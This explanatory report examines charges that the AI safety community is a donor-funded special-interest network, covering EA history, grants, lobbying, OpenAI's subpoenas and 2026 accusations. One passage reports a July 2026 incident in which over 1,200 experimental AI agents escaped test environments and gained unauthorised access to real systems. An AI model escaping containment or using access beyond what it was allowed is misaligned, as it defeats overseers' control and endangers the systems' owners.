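# The AI Safety Community as an Alleged Special-Interest Network: The Charge, the Evidence and the Effect on Public Debate

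## Who makes up the AI safety community and what it is accused of

The AI safety community is a loose collection of researchers, funders, nonprofits and campaigners who work mainly on preventing catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their concerns include engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control, and some consider human extinction a real possibility. The community is small, with roughly 1,100 people working in it full time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Much of its money comes from a few wealthy donors, and many members have friends, former colleagues or investments at the companies they warn about. Critics cite these facts when they call the community a special-interest network, meaning linked people and organisations that pursue their own aims in the name of the public good. Academics, investors and journalists on both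 the left and the right have made the charge, and the White House took it up in September 2026.

### What "AI safety" means

The term "AI safety" has a wide sense and a narrow one. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the wide sense, in which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. A study of racial bias in software then counts as much as a study of AI-assisted terrorism. They found that many researchers profess this definition but in practice treat the field as the study of catastrophes from future systems. An influential 2021 research agenda, for example, emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to this narrowing because a field's boundary affects who counts as an expert and whom policymakers consult. The charge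 of being a special-interest network is nonetheless aimed at AI safety in the narrow sense, the people who warn of catastrophe.

Researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers, form a separate community, usually called AI ethics. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* dates its emergence to the mid-2010s, when research revealed racial bias in facial recognition and in tools for prison sentencing. Its best-known figure is Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020. The two communities share some concerns, including misinformation, job losses and independent auditing, and both distrust unregulated AI development. But they have quarrelled for years, because many AI ethics researchers think speculative disasters draw attention away from people AI already harms.

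### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The movement got its name in 2012, according to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*. *Frequent questions & honest objections*, on the movement's website, lists three broad areas of work: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks such as those from AI. It also describes the movement as having no membership requirements or central authority, although a nonprofit, the Centre for Effective Altruism, runs conferences and an online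 forum.

Effective altruism's method of choosing causes led it from malaria nets to AI. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott explain in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025) that EA organisations typically rank problems by importance (how large the problem is), tractability (whether anyone can do something about it) and neglectedness (how little others are already doing). AI risk scored well on importance and neglectedness because it was a threat to everyone alive that almost nobody was studying. Many EA organisations moved their focus from global poverty to AI risk, which some critics regard as a departure from the movement's commitment to evidence.

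Longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority, strengthened the case because preventing extinction would protect everyone yet to be born, who may far outnumber all the people who have ever lived. The EA website describes longtermism as the view that helping future generations is "among the most important things we can do", and notes that not everyone in EA focuses on them. AlgorithmWatch, a critical research and advocacy group, defines it more strongly, as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions, so that lowering the probability of extinction outweighs building a hospital. People can also fear AI without being longtermists, since a catastrophe within a few decades would kill people who are already alive.

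EA and the AI safety community therefore overlap but are not the same. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, cites the roughly 340,000 lives that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, credits to its work, and reports that many EA members, including some in AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. Some prominent people in AI safety, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came from mainstream research rather than EA. Labels are also unreliable. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves only people working on AI safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denies any link to EA, although eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that others consider him a key figure in its early days. Accusers and defenders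 can therefore disagree about whether someone belongs to EA, and both have some grounds for their view.

### From mailing lists to companies and policy groups

The community began online. Around 1995, a mailing list called the Extropians attracted transhumanists, who hope technology will carry humanity beyond its biological limits. Its members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that MIRI reversed direction in 2005, after its staff realised that such a system could do great harm, including human extinction. Bostrom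 founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* made this argument widely known. Yudkowsky's followers gathered on LessWrong, a forum devoted to clear thinking.

The same circle helped start the industry. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who within weeks gave DeepMind its first major investment. OpenAI followed in 2015 with the stated goal of building general intelligence for the benefit of humanity. Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano each led its safety team for a time. Amodei left and in 2021 founded Anthropic with other senior OpenAI staff, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership to take safety seriously enough. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit from which METR later split off. METR is a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests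 AI models or reviews a company's safety claims. Frontier AI companies build the most capable models, and the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (formerly DeepMind).

Larger sums arrived in the mid-2010s. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, in 2015. The more lasting source was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, but the organisation made AI risk an official focus in 2016, and its grants to the field had reached $330 million by 2023. The money paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research and new nonprofits. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, funders focused more on policy, and some activists began campaigning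 publicly for a halt to AI development.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, treat the result as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, which its forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions hold together. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that members often live with, date and work beside one another. Its reporter's sources generally thought that people handled the resulting tensions in good faith, but the closeness still "creates the appearance of conflicts of interest". (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, and it also funds Justen's employer, so some of the best descriptions of the network come from inside it.)

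Members of the community know one another well but still disagree about Anthropic. Many people around Yudkowsky regard the company as a hypocrite that speeds up the danger it describes, while many around Coefficient Giving consider it cautious and think its place at the frontier lets it do essential safety research and warn governments. Anyone who claims the community has a single plan has to explain this basic disagreement.

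### Three versions of the charge

Accusers make three different claims:

- Billionaires are buying influence for an ideology.
- AI companies use fear to obtain rules that shut out rivals.
- Partisan or foreign interests are using the issue to weaken the country.

The claim about billionaires has supporters across the political spectrum. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, argued that EA had gained alarming influence and was driving the research agenda in AI. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, presents the movement as a justification for the oligarchy that Silicon Valley's elite wanted to build for itself. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* in the *Stanford Review*, alleges a premeditated effort, through political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits,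 to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. These critics disagree about what EA has done wrong, since Gebru accuses it of fuelling a race to build harmful systems while Wang accuses it of trying to hold back AI development.

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly with little regulation, favour the claim that established firms such as Anthropic talk about catastrophe to win expensive rules that start-ups and open-source developers cannot afford to follow. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for a related practice, in which company leaders warn that powerful AI could be disastrous and then argue that they must build it first because they are the responsible ones.

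The claim about national weakness is the one most closely tied to the Trump administration. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, the administration argues that the safety outlook would make the United States fall behind China, and President Trump has called fear of AI a hoax comparable to "Russiagate". The mild version of the claim is only about the effect of regulation, while the strong version is that opponents at home or abroad are deliberately promoting the fear. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, combines this claim with the one about donors when he attacks a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations. "Doomer" is a dismissive term for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity.

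The three claims fit together poorly. Donors who buy influence for an ideology presumably believe in it, and may spend money to slow an industry in which they hold shares. A company that uses fear to shut out rivals wants the industry to itself and need not believe in the danger. A rule could enrich the largest American companies and still slow the country down, but someone who asserts both has to name the rule and show both effects. The claims also need different proof. The claim about donors requires evidence of payments and their results, the claim about companies requires evidence of a commercial gain from a particular law, and the claim about national weakness requires evidence of a tie to a party or a foreign state. If true, the claims would bear on how much to trust the people who say AI is dangerous, but none would show that AI is safe.

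### Regulatory capture, astroturfing, and bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated company or group shapes rules for its own benefit. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, says the beneficiary can be the regulated industry or another special interest, so the term can apply to a donor's network as well as to a company. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to expect capture in AI: the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise seek help from those who have it, including the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also says the process "need not be a corrupt one". Safety nonprofits supply scarce expertise to governments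 too, so the same mechanism could work in their favour.

Astroturfing means disguising a campaign organised or funded by a few people as a spontaneous popular movement. The word plays on "grassroots" and on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. An accuser has to show that the organisers hid their sponsors or invented their support. Showing that a campaign has paid staff is not enough, since most large movements employ some.

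The phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle had joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and expected to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Both groups gain, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such arrangements succeed best when the rule is justified by a real public concern, such as alcohol. He observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that economists and legal scholars later applied the idea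 to subjects as distant as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

When the model is applied to AI, safety campaigners are the Baptists and the leading companies are the bootleggers, who can absorb the cost of licences and tests that would put a smaller rival out of business. The model offers one way to explain how sincere donors and self-interested companies could support the same rules, since the two groups need not coordinate or even like each other. It can also be tested, because a bootlegger has to want the law, and a company that lobbies against a safety bill does not fit that role. The model does not address whether the harm a law targets is real.

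### From 2023 to December 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AI ethics researchers and accelerationists pushed back, and that autumn *Politico* reported on effective altruism (EA) money behind AI policy staff in Washington. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a moratorium on state AI laws that Sacks and his allies had promoted. That autumn Sacks posted accusations of fearmongering against Anthropic, and in December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026, after prominent figures in AI called for slower development, officials attacked EA by name, and Gold (2026) reported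 in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The *Stanford Review* and *New Republic* articles appeared in October. By November effective altruists were trying to answer accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism, and the argument was still going on in early December. The evidence consists of the accusations themselves, grant and investment records, career histories, lobbying and election filings, experiments, opinion polls, expert views and the fate of bills.

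## The published accusations and how they argue

Most of the published accusations follow the same four steps. Several groups take money from the same donors, so they must be coordinating. If they are coordinating, they must have a hidden motive, and if so, their warnings about AI must be false. Few writers spell out all four steps, and some describe only the funding and leave readers to infer the rest. But each step needs its own evidence. Grant records can show who pays whom, but proving coordination would require evidence of messages, meetings or agreements. To prove a hidden motive, an accuser has to show that people privately want something other than what they publicly say they want.

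### Paid staff in Washington

The charge reached political Washington on 13 October 2023, when *Politico*'s technology lobbying reporter, Brendan Bordelon, published the first of several reports on Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the groups it funds. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised that report in *Fortune*. Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, which a 1970 law permits. Many of Bordelon's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He also reported critics' fear that a "powerful influence network" would divert Congress from more immediate rules to restrain tech companies.

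That report documented the funding. In a summary published four days later, Lazzaro also raised the question of motive, calling the influence covert and urging readers to understand "the commercial motives shaping our regulations". Yet Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker and sells no AI. The most concrete link to a company that Lazzaro gave was one fellow who had come to the Senate straight from OpenAI.

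The Horizon Institute, which runs a fellowship of this kind, answered similar criticism in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* by saying that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. The newspaper noted that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill on chip exports that many effective altruists would like. It asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. Most reporting on these placements likewise confirms that a fellow worked in an office but not whether the fellow influenced policy.

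A week after the *Politico* report, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, offered rare evidence of coordination. A person familiar with the matter said that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had been coordinating with an established think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Open Philanthropy's money had reached both. But think tanks with similar views often work together, and one pair does not establish a common plan. Matsakis also reported on a new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose co-founder said he was its only funder. His link to EA was a student group he had helped start at Harvard. Matsakis concluded that such groups might disagree on specifics but belonged to one ideological tradition. Groups with shared beliefs can make similar proposals without central direction.

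In December 2023 Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that Open Philanthropy supports, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), RAND's spokesman replied that RAND exists to conduct and share research. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited Bordelon's report in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Cruz, 2024). Cruz pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress, which is good evidence of influence.

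Cruz's evidence of motive was weaker. He argued that RAND's role was "unsurprising" because RAND had ties to AI companies that would benefit from the order and had done earlier government work on disinformation, which he linked to censorship. He cited Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, although Matheny had left it in December 2023. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, so the error makes a donor's grant look like a company's payment. Cruz was still looking for proof, and ended the letter by requesting documents.

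### "Regulatory capture" and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked the community before *Politico* did, in a 7,000-word manifesto against "doomers" published in June 2023. Gordon (2023) reported on it in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*. Andreessen borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, and suggested that people who are paid a salary or grants to spread alarm about AI are probably bootleggers. This stretches the model, because Yandle's bootlegger profits from the law itself, while a researcher's salary depends on donors staying worried and may continue whether or not any law passes. The salary is still an interest, as is the stake Andreessen's firm holds in AI start-ups, which strict licensing could make less valuable.

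On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, made the charge against Anthropic in reply to a post by its co-founder Jack Clark. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. In his two-sentence post, he named no law, and so gave no example of one that cost start-ups more than it cost Anthropic.

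Amodei rejected the accusation a week later and presented his views as close to those of Vice President JD Vance. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hoffman's support could persuade only people who trusted him, and critics of the network later listed him among its funders.

In November 2025 Sacks widened his accusation from one company to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher whose newsletter, *AI Panic*, has catalogued organisations that EA donors support. Her catalogue is evidence of shared funding, the first step in the argument. Sacks went much further, claiming that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had changed what Americans think. According to Fortune (2025), his evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought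 AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States.

The poll cannot support that conclusion. China and the United States also differ in press freedom, recent economic growth and the way their governments talk about technology, and any of these could affect the answers. A fair test would compare American opinion before and after the money arrived, or compare people the campaigns reached with people they missed. Sacks also had his own interest, as a venture capitalist with close ties to Silicon Valley investors.

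### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI was the only accuser that could legally demand the missing evidence. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor, was suing the company over its plan to become a for-profit business. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas for documents to nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven recipients in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

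Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly explained the reason. Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. Kwon had similar questions about the Midas Project, a new watchdog group that had campaigned against the restructuring. These questions were reasonable, because secret funding of the criticism by a rival would have been a clear case of the hidden sponsorship that other accusers only allege.

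The demands went well beyond Musk, however. *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is very hostile to the company, reproduces all nine requests to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Several concern Musk or his associates, but the fifth is for the names of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates, and the seventh is for all documents and communications about SB 53, a California AI transparency bill that Encode had helped draft and the legislature was still considering. Kwon replied that "all" is standard opening language, which lawyers negotiate down, and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill.

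Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and he called the subpoena an attempt to intimidate critics. A sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home as he sat down to dinner. Kwon said this was a routine way to serve papers and that the server had phoned ahead. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, wrote that if OpenAI had asked only whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said it instead wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reports that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but wrote of the subpoenas, "this doesn't seem great".

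The search produced little. By Kwon's account, Calvin's lawyers said that some of the documents did not exist and refused to hand over others, and evidence collection ended with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Kwon published the requests but no evidence that Musk had paid or directed either group. A refusal proves nothing by itself, since campaigners have ordinary reasons to keep their talks with legislators private. The court also limited what OpenAI could learn from the other side. In August 2025 a magistrate judge postponed questions about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). A jury later rejected Musk's lawsuit, according to PBS, but that verdict does not establish who backed the nonprofits.

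### The network reports of 2026

The accusations published in 2026 describe a much larger network. *The $43 Billion Machine*, from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, alleges that EA donors and people around Anthropic have built a vast political operation whose "front groups" "launder donor intent" through talk of safety. About $37.8 billion of the total, more than 85%, is pledged money that nobody has yet given away. The money already spent includes Coefficient Giving's grants for every cause, such as global health, and the list of alleged fronts includes the Tides Foundation and Arabella Advisors, which are known mainly for progressive causes other than AI. Bull Moose also calculates that 99.8% of these donors' political giving went to Democrats. If that is right, it shows which party they prefer, but it does not separate giving related to AI from giving for other reasons.

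Others repeated the figures without these qualifications. The *New York Post* introduced the figures with the claim that "doomers have been spending a fortune". In *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a technology blogger called the newspaper's account "deceptive even for them".

One of the groups Bull Moose calls a front is the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, the center signed a statement accusing the company of racing to build the kind of AI that the company itself warns about (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, press release, 2026). A group that worked for Anthropic's owners would hardly attack the company just before a share sale. An accuser could answer that the quarrel is a disguise, but if both praise and attacks count as proof of coordination,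 no evidence could count against the charge.

On 17 September 2026 the *Washington Examiner* published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which argues that allies of the company back organisations that warn about AI. Four days later the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The piece describes a "reinforcing system" in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power.

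The foundation's best point is that investors in AI companies also support the bodies that assess those companies, which is a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest. Much of the rest is guilt by association. The main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 proposed ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's posts and in 2023 joined an OpenAI advisory committee on public participation in setting AI rules. The foundation infers from these two facts, both on record, that people who once policed social media now want to police AI, much as Cruz had argued two years earlier. But Ovadya's connections are through the National Endowment for Democracy and the German Marshall Fund, a different network from the EA donors on Bull Moose's map. The foundation also notes that the head of the evaluator METR has advocated open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate.

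Wang's article in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student publication, makes the most detailed case for coordination. Its account starts on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had escaped their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced AI bills. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the government to slow the automated development of AI. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, gave the letter organisational support.

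Wang then traces those nonprofits to EA. One Guidelight leader, Page Hedley, has had an EA forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from a fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency founder. The other leader, Steven Adler, once donated to a political committee that Anthropic's money also supports. Both of the bills' sponsors had received donations connected to Anthropic.

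These details show that people with EA ties helped organise the letter, which named the two nonprofits, but they do not show a "premeditated effort". Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed in 2022, about two years before Hedley joined Longview. Sharing a political committee with Anthropic shows a shared preference. The security incident is a simpler explanation for the timing, since it was public and alarming, and Ted Lieu, one of the two sponsors, gave it as his reason for acting. Proof of premeditation would be a plan from before 21 July, or messages in which the organisers agreed to mislead people about the incident.

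The accusation of astroturfing has a similar gap. Effective altruists had a part in the origins of Humans First, a campaign that asks conservatives to support limits on AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some Trump allies therefore wonder whether the campaign is "astroturf". *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, from the partisan newsletter Dossier, calls it a "censorship vehicle" that the EA left built. But more than 60 Trump loyalists with large followings of their own, including Steve Bannon, signed one of its letters, so the campaign has not invented its support. It is still fair to ask whether it was open enough about its founders and donors, and how much of the label fits depends on the answer.

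Defenders made weak arguments too. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that spread around the world, some people alleged a plot. The newsletter Obsolete replied that no astroturf campaign could win 100 million views in a day. A large audience shows that many people were interested, but not whether anyone helped plan the announcement. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) alleged a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" but added that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Both can be true, because sincere people also hire publicists and time their announcements, so evidence of orchestration is not evidence of bad faith.

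*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that by late September Trump's allies were casting Amodei as the face of "doomerism". Johnston, who runs a safety group and whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, responded in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He conceded that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, but argued that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets", since people close to the AI industry were heavily promoting it. Even if the accusers do fail their own standard, that does not clear the safety groups, and Johnston is hardly neutral because he runs one of them.

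### The critique from the left

Critics on the left often agree with Sacks that the warnings serve the companies, but they see talk of doom as a form of advertising. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, which may attract investors and customers. These critics also argue that a debate about extinction leaves less time for wages, surveillance or discrimination. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, the editor Josh Marshall finds it bizarre that the industry calls AI essential and inevitable while giving it a significant chance of killing everyone. He observes that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are common among both the people building AI and those warning about it.

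*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) makes the complaint about priorities through satire. Greenwood imagines a country that ignores the aviation engineers who study drones hitting passenger jets and spends nearly all its money on recent graduates and bloggers who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The satire makes a serious point about who gets money and attention, but it assumes, without showing, that an AI catastrophe is about as unlikely as dogs growing thumbs.

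The advertising theory explains some of what companies say, and Marshall is right that their message is strange. The theory explains the wider community less well. Yudkowsky's institute turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, long before there were chatbots to sell, and many nonprofits that give the same warning have no product. Fear of AI also hurts the companies' business, because it encourages lawmakers to restrict them. Andreessen and Sacks, who know technology investing well, treated the warnings as a threat to it. A company may still gain more from investors impressed by the warnings than it loses through regulation, but proponents of the theory have to show that it does, and that its leaders give the warnings for that reason.

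### Why a bad motive does not make a claim false

Even if an accuser proved everything up to the third step (one donor paid all the groups, they followed a plan, and their leaders secretly wanted power), it would not follow that AI is safe. Drawing that conclusion would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. An umbrella seller has an obvious reason to forecast rain, but the forecast may still be right. Whether an AI system can escape human control depends on the system and the people guarding it, not on whether anyone funded safety groups.

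Not every accuser takes this last step. The critics in Bordelon's report worried about which problems Congress would tackle first, and someone can object to the funding of congressional staff while believing that AI is dangerous. But words such as "hoax", "propaganda" and "fear-mongering" imply that the fear is false or exaggerated, and the accusers who use them usually offer evidence about money.

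A speaker's interests matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. If an experiment is published in enough detail to repeat, other people can check the result without trusting the researcher. Most people cannot check an employee's claim that a company is hiding a danger, or an expert's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe, so it is sensible to ask what the speaker stands to gain. The July incident was easier to believe than most warnings because OpenAI was reporting an embarrassing failure of its own systems.

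### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a speaker's interest should matter. In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some risk from AI is real, and then hears a warning. How far the listener should revise that estimate depends on how often a speaker with that interest would give the warning if the risk were real, and how often if it were not.

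In this example, a speaker with nothing to gain warns 80% of the time when the risk is real and 20% of the time when it is not. If the risk is real in 100 of 1,000 cases, the speaker gives 80 correct warnings in those cases and 180 false alarms in the other 900. Since 80 of the 260 warnings are correct, a listener who hears one should put the risk at about 31%. The table repeats the calculation for a speaker who profits from alarm and for one who loses a lot by speaking.

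| Speaker | Warns if the risk is real | Warns if it is not | Correct warnings per 1,000 cases | False alarms per 1,000 cases | Chance of a real risk after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 80% | 20% | 80 | 180 | about 31% |
| Interested | 90% | 70% | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| Pays dearly to speak | 30% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 40% |

A warning from a speaker with a vested interest raises the listener's estimate of the risk only slightly, from 10% to 12.5%, because that speaker would probably have raised the alarm anyway. The accusers have a point here, but the estimate still rises. Showing that a witness is biased can remove the reason the witness gave for worrying, which returns the listener to whatever the other evidence supports. The warning would lower the estimate only if the speaker warned more often when the danger was false than when it was real, which is a much stronger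 accusation than bias.

People who would lose a lot by giving a warning rarely give one, and almost never without cause, so their warnings carry more weight. Coxon seems to fit, since by Goertzel's account he left Anthropic two months before he would have received his equity. Goertzel's main objection was that Coxon had been convinced of the danger before he joined an AI company. If so, he might have resigned in protest whatever he saw there, and the chance of a false alarm was higher than 5%. Giving up money is better evidence that a person is sincere than that they have learned something new.

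How much ten warnings add to one depends on whether the speakers formed their opinions independently. If ten interested speakers did, so that one speaker's mistake didn't make another's more likely, their warnings together would raise the listener's probability from 10% to about 58%. (The starting odds are 1 to 9, and each warning multiplies them by 90/70.) If all ten repeat whatever a common funder wants them to say, the first warning raises the probability to 12.5% and the other nine add no information.

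Real groups with one funder fall somewhere between these cases. A donor who dictates nothing but gives only to people already worried about AI will still end up with ten worried groups, all sincere, and the public will hear from them more often than from researchers the donor passed over. To judge how independent the groups are, it helps to know whether they ever contradict their funder or one another, and whether people with other sources of money reach the same conclusion.

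The accusations need the same scrutiny. Cruz took much of his case from Bordelon, and the *New York Post* took its figures from Bull Moose, so the four accounts rest largely on two sources. An investor who says that AI is safe also has an interest in the debate, and deserves about as much credit as an interested party who says that it is not.

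## Grant and investment records: who pays for AI safety work

Public records partly show how far the groups that warn about AI depend on the same donors. American private foundations file yearly tax returns, Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, many nonprofits name their supporters, and Anthropic had to describe its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Critics are right that one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplies most of the charitable money in the field and invested early in Anthropic. They have a harder time showing that the groups depend on Anthropic's success.

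### The largest donor

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three.

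These figures are commitments, and some of the money will arrive years later. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million, so that payment is probably the first of three yearly instalments. Actual spending in 2026 is therefore likely to be well below $1 billion.

The totals depend as much on what counts as AI safety work as on timing. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* gives two much lower figures for 2024, about $50 million from the grantmaker's own progress report and $63.6 million from an outside analysis. The $50 million covers only technical research, while the $168 million also includes security and fieldbuilding. Even the $168 million may leave out grants for policy work, which worry critics in Washington most.

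Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's main foundation, paid out $377 million for all causes in the year to June 2024 and ended the year with $7.9 billion in assets, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Ten years earlier it had paid out $2.4 million. Longterm Wiki puts Coefficient's total grants in 2025 at over $1 billion, so the $351 million for AI safety would be about a third of that year's giving.

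### Tallinn, Buterin and FTX

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has supported the field for longer than Moskovitz has. He gives largely on the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks panels of advisers to assess applicants. His donations funded roughly $50 million in grants in 2024, mostly for work on AI.

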